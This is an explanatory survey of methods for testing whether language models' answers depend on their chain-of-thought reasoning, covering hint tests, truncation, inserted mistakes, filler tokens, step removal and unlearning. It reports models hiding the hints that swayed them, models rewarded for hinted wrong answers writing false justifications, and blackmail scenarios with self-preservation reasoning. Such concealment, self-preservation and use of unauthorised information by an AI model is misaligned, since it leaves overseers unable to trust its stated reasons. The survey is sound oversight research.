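# Testing whether a model's decisions depend on its explanations: generic tests and task-specific probes

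## What it means for a decision to depend on an explanation

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain their answers in ordinary language. A model that rejects a job applicant can add a paragraph about the applicant's experience, and a model that solves a sum can show its steps. The model produces both the answer and the explanation by predicting text, which doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches how it reached the answer. This matters because people want to use explanations for oversight. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) suggest scanning them for signs of racial bias, deception or power-seeking, which works only if the explanations accurately reflect what happens inside the model.

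Researchers have two main ways to check whether a model's explanation matches its decision. In generic tests, they apply the same edit or question to any task and observe the model's outputs. Task-specific probes are small classifiers that take the model's internal state as input and predict a label defined for one task. Either kind of check means little unless it is clear which relation is being tested, because the literature uses "faithfulness" for several different relations between a text and a decision.

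### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A selection procedure picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Write Q for the question (with any instructions), C for the reasoning text and A for the answer. In the notation of *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025), slightly shortened, a model that reasons first and answers afterwards follows

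p(C, A | Q) = p(C | Q) × p(A | Q, C)

where each factor is in turn a product of one probability per token. The last factor is the one to keep in mind. When the model reaches the answer, its input contains both the question and the reasoning, and the formula leaves open how much each of them contributes.

The selection procedure usually involves chance. A model asked the same question a hundred times can produce a hundred different reasoning texts and more than one answer, so a statement about "the model's answer" is often a statement about a proportion, such as option B in 70 runs out of 100.

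The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. At each position, a layer combines the vectors from that position and earlier ones into a new vector, using weights, which are numbers set during training. These new vectors are the model's activations, one for each layer and token position, and the top layer's activations yield the probabilities for the next token. The activations at one position therefore depend only on that token and the tokens before it.

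The order in which a model writes its explanation and its answer therefore matters. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A post-hoc explanation is one written after the answer, or written to justify an answer that was already settled. Siegel and colleagues call the two orders explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. But text that comes before the answer can still be post-hoc if the model would have given the same answer whatever the text contained.

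### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the definition of faithfulness that most later work adopts. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's answer, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. It can have either property without the other. In the paper's example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no explanation.

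Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand that process and not need the explanation. They also reject usefulness as a measure, using the example of a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect how the system reached its answer.

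The definition also needs to allow for degrees. Any explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that strict faithfulness is unattainable and that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and set of inputs.

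### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

Siegel and colleagues divide faithfulness further. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation reflects the model's decision process. Causal faithfulness also requires causal dependence, which means that the answer would have been different had the explanation's content been different.

In one of their examples, the explanation is at least partly faithful even though the decision does not depend on it. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, had to judge whether a description of people in a carriage drawn by four horses supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that the horses are scrawny. It gave a probability of 75% to "leaves open" and about 24% to "contradicts". When the experimenters inserted the word "joyous" to describe the horses, the probability of "contradicts" rose to 94%, and the model then wrote that the horses are joyous and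 therefore not scrawny. The explanation names the word that changed the answer, so it has at least some explanatory faithfulness. But the model gave its verdict before it began to explain. Because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, an explanation written after the answer can describe how the model reached it, accurately or not, but cannot have influenced it.

A decision can also depend causally on an explanation that is not faithful. The model's words might carry information that human readers cannot see, either because their meanings gradually drifted or because training happened to reward a hidden code. The answer would then depend on the text, but a person reading it would learn nothing true about the grounds for the answer. Siegel and colleagues give another reason to measure dependence separately. A capable model may solve an easy problem without any written reasoning, so its answer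 will not depend on the text even if every line is sound.

### The causal picture

A causal diagram can show the question, the explanation and the answer as three points, with arrows from the question to the explanation, from the explanation to the answer, and from the question directly to the answer. In causal analysis, the explanation in this diagram is called a mediator, which *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) defines as an intermediate node between a cause and its effect. When a model generates text left to right and the explanation comes before the answer, all three effects are possible, and the strength of each varies with the model and the task.

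Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, distinguished four ways the prompt, the reasoning and the answer can be causally related. In a chain, the prompt affects the reasoning, and only the reasoning directly affects the answer. In a common-cause structure, the prompt affects both, but the reasoning has no effect on the answer. Bao and colleagues describe the model as reasoning in the first case and explaining a belief in the second. In full connection, the prompt affects both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning also affects the answer. In isolation, neither the prompt's wording nor the reasoning affects the answer.

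Across six tasks, Bao and colleagues found three of these structures in a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. On addition problems, planting wrong digits in the reasoning only lowered accuracy from 78% to 76%, while adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested a wrong answer lowered it to 23%, even though the reasoning stayed the same. On school word problems, wrong numbers in the reasoning lowered accuracy from 74% to 2%, and the misleading sentence had no effect. On three other tasks, including multiplication, both the prompt and the reasoning affected the answer, which is full connection. The model is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning can vary by task. Bao and colleagues also inferred that an arrow was missing when they found no statistically significant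 effect, which is weaker than showing that the arrow is absent.

Here, "causal" refers to what happens while the model runs. *CausalFlip* (2026) calls chain-of-thought reasoning correlational, arguing that each step follows patterns in text and not necessarily the causes in the subject matter, but such reasoning can still cause the model's answer.

The picture yields three questions that are easy to run together.

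1. Does the text influence the answer? This is causal dependence, and it concerns the arrow from explanation to answer.
2. Does the text name what influenced the answer? This is disclosure, the explanation's mention of a factor that influenced the answer. It compares the content of the text with the causes of the answer.
3. Was the answer settled before the text began? This concerns the direct arrow, and whether the question alone had already fixed the outcome.

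Whether an answer is predictable before the reasoning begins does not determine whether it depends on that reasoning. An entirely predictable answer may still change if somebody replaces the reasoning with an argument for another option. An answer that is open at the start may also depend very little on the words that follow, because the model computes new activations at every token and can make progress there that the words do not express.

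### A misleading hint, followed through

In an invented example, an experimenter asks a model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Jupiter or (D) Venus. The model normally gives the correct answer, Jupiter. The experimenter then adds a line to the prompt, "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model writes that Mars is small, that small bodies turn quickly and that Mars must therefore have the shortest day. It answers B without mentioning the professor in its reasoning.

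To find out whether the text influenced the answer, the experimenter can mix and match. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, did this with pairs of questions, for example whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan and whether he is similar to Neptune. Pairing a changed question with the old reasoning shows what the question does directly. Pairing the old question with the changed reasoning shows what passes through the text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied the same scheme to hints. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted option when the model receives question x and reasoning c, and let a subscript h mark the version with the hint. Then, averaged over many questions,

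direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose option B has probability 0.05 with the plain question and the reasoning that normally goes with it. Adding the hint while keeping that reasoning raises the figure to 0.15, so the direct effect is 0.10. Taking the hint away again and substituting the reasoning about small planets gives 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.55. Most of the hint's force passes through the text. (The two effects need not add up to the total. With both the hint and the hinted reasoning in place, B might reach 0.90, because each strengthens the other.)

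The text influences the answer, but it doesn't mention the professor, who also influenced it. Tests of this kind often find such omissions, and the usual conclusion is that the explanation is unfaithful. But Zaman and Srivastava regard an explanation as a compressed account and argue that one that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. That seems half right in the planet example. The claim about small bodies did lead the model to B, but a reader who sees only that claim won't know why the model made it.

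For the last question, the experimenter can keep the hint, forbid any reasoning and ask for the answer at once. If B comes out with probability 0.95, it was settled before the text began. Say that the figure is 0.30. Then the hint made B more likely and left the matter open. The planet example therefore gets yes, no and no. Other runs on the same question, with the same final answer, would get other combinations:

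| How the model arrives at B | Does the text influence the answer? | Does the text name the hint? | Was the answer settled beforehand? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hint tilts the reasoning, and the reasoning leads to B | Yes | No | No |
| The model would give B at once, and no change to the text alters that | No | No | Yes |
| The same, except that the text cites the professor | No | Yes | Yes |
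| The text weighs the professor's view against the facts and comes down for B | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model would give B at once, but an argument for C in place of the text would turn it | Yes | No | Yes |

Some cases in real models are close to the top row. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a small open model trained to reason at length, exam questions with a professor's hint towards a wrong option. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one reasoning text that reached the hinted option without mentioning the hint. They cut the text off after each sentence, placed each fragment after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The longer the fragment, the more often the model chose the hinted option, and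 the rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. Hinted texts also contained the word "Wait", a common sign that the model is about to reconsider, 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning and prefer this account to the idea that the model starts with its answer and invents a justification.

Their experiment is strong evidence that the text influences the answer, at least where a hint works. It is less decisive about whether the answer was settled before the model wrote the text. The procedure removes the hint, so it measures what the text can do on its own. A model that was going to answer B from its first token might have written a text just as capable of gradually leading an unhinted copy of itself to B.

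The balance between direct and indirect effects also depends on the form of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava compared three forms in open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using reasoning that another language model had classified as not mentioning the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and task, but it exceeded the direct effect only in some cases. When the hint was XML markup stating the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. When the hint was a black square beside the correct option in each worked example and beside the suggested option in the question, most of the effect passed through the reasoning. In a check against human annotation, the classifier detected only 31% of mentions, so some of the reasoning may have mentioned the hint after all.

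### What each kind of check needs

A generic test runs the same procedure on any task and needs no classifier trained for that task. Most generic tests require only prompting the model and reading its output. For example, the experimenter edits the reasoning and sees whether the answer changes, or adds a hint and sees whether the text mentions it. Some tests also use the probabilities of the possible answers, which the companies behind closed models do not always release. A few alter the model's weights, for example to make it unlearn the content of one reasoning step. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls these parametric tests, as opposed to contextual tests, which intervene on the text. Parametric tests still count as generic here because they don't need examples labeled for a particular task.

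Training a task-specific probe requires labels and access to the model's weights, which are needed to record activations. A researcher could run a model on a thousand hinted questions like the planet question, record the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, and label each run by whether the model went on to choose the hinted option. The probe is a small classifier trained to predict that label from those activations. If it succeeds on runs outside its training data, the eventual choice is decodable at that point, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

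Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that checks that look only at a model's outputs measure self-consistency, the agreement of those outputs with one another, and never faithfulness. A model could produce its answers and its explanations through separate internal processes and still keep the two in agreement. Siegel and colleagues reply that if editing part of the input changes the output, the model's process does depend on that part. They add that examining a model's internals can mislead too, and cite a method for reading a model's knowledge from its activations that often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues have the stronger argument about causal dependence, since an edit can directly test a claim about what would have happened under a different text. Parcalabescu and Frank's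 objection has more force against the further conclusion that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

### Scoring a detector

Many generic tests and most probes produce a score that is meant to be higher when, for example, an explanation is unfaithful. To evaluate such a detector, researchers run it on cases whose status they already know and commonly report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

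Suppose a detector gives three unfaithful explanations the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four faithful ones 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair an unfaithful explanation with a faithful one. The 0.9 is higher than all four faithful scores, and the 0.7 and 0.4 are each higher than all but the 0.8. The detector orders ten of the twelve pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means the detector ranks cases backwards.

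AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it needs no cut-off between "faithful" and "unfaithful" and does not change with the share of unfaithful cases in the sample. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it can mislead anyone who wants to use one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector above catches two out of three unfaithful explanations and raises a false alarm on one in four faithful ones. If only 10 of 1,000 explanations were unfaithful, the same rates would produce about 7 correct alarms and nearly 250 false ones. Computing an AUROC also requires cases already known to be faithful or unfaithful, and nobody can determine this by observing a model's decision process directly. Researchers generally have to construct such cases by designing a task or training a model so that they know in advance what the answer depends on.

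## Editing the explanation to see whether the answer changes

The most direct way to test whether a model's answer causally depends on its explanation is to change the explanation. An experimenter lets the model reason as usual, edits the reasoning, places the edited text after the same question and asks for the answer again. This test works on any task with a definite answer, but only for reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

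### Four edits and what each isolates

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied four edits that many later studies reuse. They ran their main model, an assistant with 175 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 reasoning texts per question, averaging four sentences each. After each text, they used a fixed prompt to ask the model for the single most likely answer.

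Truncation, or early answering, tests whether the answer is fixed before the explanation ends. The experimenters cut each explanation short after each sentence in turn, starting with no explanation, and had the model answer from what remained. They counted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the full explanation. If a model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three sentences didn't change it.

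To summarise these counts, they plotted the share of matching answers against the fraction of the text that the model had seen. The area over the curve (AOC) is the area between this curve and the top of the graph. They computed it separately for each length of text and took a weighted average:

AOC = Σ w_n × (1 − A_n)

Here A_n is the area under the curve for texts with n sentences, and w_n is the share of texts with that length. Suppose the answers for four-sentence texts match 40%, 50%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the time after zero, one, two, three and four sentences. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.675, so the AOC for these texts is 0.325. An AOC of 0 would mean that truncation never changed the answer.

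Inserting a mistake into the reasoning contradicts information that truncation would only remove. Lanham and colleagues had a second language model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, the correct option. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. A model that ignored its own reasoning would still have chosen 7.2%. The researchers estimated that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake, so some of the altered texts may not have contained an error.

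| Task | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
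| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The two edits rank the tasks almost identically. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra and less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. How much the model relied on its reasoning did not match how much the reasoning helped. Reasoning barely improved accuracy on the logic puzzles, yet they had the second-highest AOC. The model also relied on its reasoning about as much on HellaSwag as on MMLU, even though reasoning lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag.

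Paraphrasing tests whether the model stored useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, since rewording the explanation should destroy that information. A language model that could not see the question reworded the opening of each explanation, and the original model wrote the rest. Rewording the whole explanation would have shown little, because the last sentences almost always state the answer. Accuracy stayed close to its original level on almost all tasks, which is evidence that this model did not hide useful information in its wording.

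The fourth edit replaces the reasoning with filler tokens, which are strings of dots. A longer text gives the model more computation whatever the words are, and filler isolates that effect. Lanham and colleagues tried strings up to the length of the longest reasoning they had collected for each question. Accuracy didn't rise, and on some tasks it fell slightly.

This result no longer holds for all models. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points for small open models on MMLU and ARC, two of the benchmarks in the table. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler made many frontier models better at arithmetic, though GLM-5 did not improve significantly. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), open-weight models gained only when the filler stood between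 the question and the answer, as expected, since a model can't work on a question it hasn't yet received. But *Think Fast* (2026) found practically no effect across many pooled benchmarks, although repeating the question gave some models a modest boost. The gains seem to be specific to certain tasks and prompts. Where they occur, an answer can depend on the presence of a text without depending on its content, and filler helps to distinguish the two.

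### Why the scores follow accuracy

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used the crudest form of truncation, removing all of the reasoning and measuring how often the answer stayed the same. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers depended less on the reasoning when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Lanham and colleagues suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might do better with a smaller model.

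Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They suspected that weak models often keep the same answer simply because they favour one letter. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options and asked again without any reasoning:

U = share of questions with the same answer with and without reasoning

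N = share of questions with the same letter before and after shuffling, without reasoning

normalised score = U / N

A hypothetical model that always picks A has U = 1 and N = 1, so its normalised score is 1. A strong model might keep its answer on 90% of four-option questions (U = 0.90). When the options move, it follows the correct one to its new letter, so it picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time (N ≈ 0.25), and its normalised score is about 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6. The unnormalised scores, 1 and 0.90, would make the first model look slightly less faithful than the second.

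By both measures, larger Llama 2 models depended less on their reasoning, which supports part of the original finding. But the high scores of the smallest Pythia models, which have as few as 70 million parameters, became low after normalisation. The normalised score also correlated strongly with accuracy across models and tasks, with an R² (the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for) of 0.74, against 0.025 for the unnormalised score. Bentham and colleagues doubted that a valid measure of faithfulness would correlate so strongly with accuracy, since this would imply that a model reasons differently from its plausible explanations whenever it solves a task well.

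Part of that correlation comes from the formula. A more accurate model follows the correct option more often when it moves, which lowers N and raises the score whatever role the reasoning plays. The 0.74 therefore doesn't measure how much of the original score was due to accuracy. The original score is also hard to interpret when accuracy is very high. On ARC Easy, the model tested by Lanham and colleagues was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so the two answers had to agree on at least 92% of questions. Such high agreement shows that removing the reasoning rarely changes the answer, but it is poor evidence that the reasoning misdescribes how the model reached that answer.

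### Removing one step at a time

The edits so far give one verdict on a whole text, but a text can contain one sentence that matters and twenty that don't. The step-removal score deletes each step in turn, keeps everything else, and averages the effect on the final answer's probability. For a question Q, reasoning C with n steps and final answer A, it is

score = (1/n) × Σ |P(A | Q, C) − P(A | Q, C without step i)|

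In an invented example, a model must find the speed of a train that covers 60 kilometres in 45 minutes. Its explanation has four steps: restating the distance and time, converting 45 minutes to 0.75 hours, dividing 60 by 0.75 to get 80, and confirming that this is a reasonable speed for a train. Given all four steps, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the answer of 80 kilometres per hour.

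| Deleted step | Probability of the answer | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Restating the figures | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 2. Converting minutes to hours | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3. Dividing | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 4. Commenting on the result | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The changes add up to 0.63, so the average over the four steps is about 0.16. Almost all of the total comes from deleting the division. If the same division were in a text of 40 steps and no other deletion had any effect, the average would fall to about 0.014, even though the answer would depend on the text just as heavily. The average therefore penalises long texts, and the individual changes are more informative.

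Deletion also leaves the later steps in place. If the model had added "So the answer is 80" at the end, deleting the division might not have changed the answer. Similarly, when two steps contain the same information, deleting only one may not change the answer even if the model relies on that information. FaithCoT-Bench includes a score of this kind alongside human labels, and *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that detection with such metrics fails where models are wrong.

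Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score that can detect a duplicated step. They don't delete anything. They add small random offsets to the numbers in a step and prompt the model for its answer immediately after it. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too:

necessity = P(A | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(A | earlier steps intact, step altered)

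sufficiency = P(A | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(A | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Suppose a model calculates 12 × 15 = 180 in its explanation and then repeats the multiplication as a check. Changing the check may not affect the answer while the first calculation is intact, in which case the check's necessity is near zero. If the experimenter corrupts the first calculation and the intact check brings the model back to 180, the check's sufficiency is high. A check that the model ignores would score low on both.

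The 2026 revision of the paper covers eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. It classifies steps with a score of 0.005 or less as decorative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Large effects were concentrated in a small share of steps. In one smaller model's solutions to problems from AIME, a harder competition, the average score was around 0.03 and only 6.4% of steps exceeded 0.3. Influential and decorative steps alternated within the same text, and in some of the decorative steps the model appeared to check its own work.

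A step with a low score may still be useful, because the score measures only how the step affects an answer given immediately after it. A line that sets up an equation may have little effect until the model solves the equation ten lines later. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and can miss causal routes, and they partly address this with a further experiment. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's texts and gave the model the shortened versions, it kept most of its accuracy. When they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead, accuracy dropped quickly. At least in mathematics, then, the model can do without many low-scoring steps even when they are all removed together. Such a step may still have contributed to the original run, though, if the model can reconstruct it when it is missing.

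### When the answer stays the same

A model may reconstruct deleted text, and this is the main obstacle to inferring from an unchanged answer that the model didn't use the text. In the train example, deleting the conversion to 0.75 hours causes a drop of only 0.05. The model may never have used that line, or it may have read the figure from the line in the original run and worked out the conversion from the question once the line was gone. Both explanations predict the same result, and the second becomes more likely as models improve.

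Models also reach correct answers despite errors in their reasoning. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) found that this recovery was more frequent when the error was obvious and when the context gave more evidence for the correct answer. The result of a mistake test therefore depends partly on how obvious the inserted mistake is. If the model writes the rest of the reasoning itself, as in the version used by Lanham and colleagues, it can also correct the mistake in writing. The answer then stays the same because of the written correction, but the test treats the unchanged answer as evidence that the model doesn't depend on its reasoning.

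One remedy is to keep removing the content whenever it returns. Macar and colleagues have the model regenerate its reasoning until an idea no longer appears anywhere later in the text, and only then record the answer. They use the number of attempts this takes as a measure of the idea's resilience. They applied the method to scenarios in which a model may resort to blackmail, where the reasoning sometimes contains sentences about self-preservation, and found that those sentences had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail. The method cannot stop a model from using an idea that it no longer writes down.

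Another approach, used in *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to rely on its reasoning and then prevents the answer's positions from drawing directly on the question's activations. The answer can still draw on the activations over the reasoning text, which the model computed with access to the question, so information from the question can reach the answer without appearing in the words. CASE also makes the model more dependent on its reasoning, so it doesn't reveal how an unmodified model reached its answers.

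Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, go after the source of the reconstruction. A text edit removes a fact from the page and leaves it in the weights, where the model can retrieve it. Their method, FUR, tries to remove it from the weights:

1. The model writes its reasoning, and the experimenters split it into sentences.
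2. For one sentence at a time, they train a copy of the model to make that sentence less probable. They target only content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and change only a part of each layer that earlier research linked to stored facts.
3. They ask the original and the altered copy the same question, with no reasoning allowed, and compare the answers.

They count the explanation as faithful if erasing any one of its sentences changes the answer. The training could also change the answer by damaging the model, so they included several controls. For Llama 3 8B on ARC Challenge, unlearning reduced the probability of the target sentence by 43% on average, while 98% of answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset stayed the same. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.9% to 63.8%.

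The study compared unlearning with inserted mistakes on four models and four sets of questions. Unlearning changed the answer for a larger share of explanations in 12 of the 16 combinations. For Llama 3 8B on ARC Challenge, unlearning changed 40% of answers and mistakes changed 16%, which fits the idea that models often recover from a text edit. One exception was Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where unlearning changed 22% of answers and mistakes changed 50%.

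Tutek and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on faithfulness. When the answer survives, the explanation may have been unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have missed its target, or the model may have had a second valid route to the answer. They also found that the answer changed more often when they erased a step more thoroughly (a correlation of 0.935), and took this as a sign that the explanations were generally faithful. However, stronger unlearning could also do more damage to related knowledge, and testing 20 randomly chosen questions is a weak check for such damage.

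Unlearning tests something different from the text edits. The model gives both of its answers without reasoning, so no explanation is present to influence them. A changed answer suggests that the explanation stated something the model relies on when it answers directly, which is closer to explanatory faithfulness than to causal dependence. The method therefore applies only to questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and the experimenters limited their results to those. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) accepts the same restriction for a test that removes internal features active in both modes of answering. Neither method covers problems that a model can solve only by writing out its work, where the answer is most likely to depend on the text.

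### When the answer changes

A changed answer needs checking, even though it looks like a stronger result than an unchanged one because only the edit differs between the two runs. If the experimenter samples answers, some will change without any edit. A model that picks option B in 70% of runs and option C in the rest will give different answers to two identical prompts 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Comparing the probabilities of the answers avoids this problem when the reasoning is fixed. If the model rewrites part of its reasoning after the edit, the experimenter needs a baseline in which it rewrites the same part without an edit.

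Even when chance is ruled out, the edit may have changed the answer for some reason other than the missing content. Edited reasoning is often unlike anything the model has encountered. It might break off in the middle, refer to a result that is no longer there, or consist of a hundred dots. The model may answer differently because the input is strange. Lanham and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why filler lowered accuracy on some tasks. Zaman and Srivastava replace the entire reasoning with a single ellipsis, citing evidence that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements, but a single ellipsis in place of reasoning is still unusual input.

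A test that inserts mistakes can mislead even when the mistakes look natural. Language models are sensitive to false statements in their input and will often abandon an answer they otherwise give consistently. Tutek and colleagues point out that a planted error may override the reasoning the model was actually using. The answer then changes because the error is persuasive, and the original sentence may have had no effect. A mistake test therefore shows that different text would have changed the answer, but not that the original text produced the original answer.

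A paraphrase is a useful control for both problems. If rewording a step changes the answer as often as falsifying it does, the disturbance itself is probably responsible, whereas if only the falsified version changes the answer, the step's content matters. For deletions, an experimenter can also remove an irrelevant step, such as the comment on the train's speed, and compare the two drops in probability.

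Instead of editing explanations by hand, Macar and colleagues have the model continue from the same point many times and select the continuations that have the property they want, such as the absence of a certain argument. Every text in the comparison is then one the model could have written itself. In decision-making tasks, outside edits had small and unstable effects compared with this resampling, so unnatural input can hide an influence as well as create the appearance of one. However, continuations that lack one argument may also differ in other respects, and examining a single sentence takes many runs.

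## Changing the input to see what the explanation leaves out

Editing an explanation can show that the answer depends on it, but the explanation may still omit whatever else influenced the answer. To find omissions, experimenters instead add or alter something in the question, check that the answer changes, and see whether the explanation mentions the alteration. This test of disclosure works for post-hoc explanations as well as for reasoning written before the answer.

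### The hint test

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure or worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. These features changed models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models rarely mentioned the features in their reasoning.

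Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study, describes several kinds of hint. One attributed an answer to a Stanford professor and another placed it in made-up metadata. A third told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide for itself whether to use it. Some hints were right and some were wrong. The test has four steps:

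1. Ask the question without the hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with the hint.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the remaining explanations mention the hint.

disclosure rate = switches whose explanation mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted option

The third step matters because if a model would have chosen C anyway, an explanation that doesn't mention a note saying "C" leaves out nothing that influenced the answer.

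Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, averaged over the types of hint. For the more troubling hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The explanations that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic also tested whether training could raise these rates. The researchers trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model that needed its written reasoning more would also state more of the reasons for its answers in it. Disclosure initially rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but levelled off at rates of 28% and 20%. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers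 that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong option instead.

All of these were multiple-choice questions that a model could answer with little written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might be less able to omit its real reasons on tasks that require it to write out its work.

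### A replication on twelve open models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions came from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and he used six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong option. Five kinds added text to the prompt, and with these the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size (R² = 0.07).

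DeepSeek R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the original study. Young gives three possible reasons: his hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. His hint about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the answer, whereas Anthropic's left the choice to the model. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

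The overall rate also depends on which hints cause the most switches. The unauthorised-access hint caused 3,232 switches, while a claim that the model had previously chosen the hinted option caused 650. Giving the five hints equal weight would lower the rate from 69.7% to about 63%.

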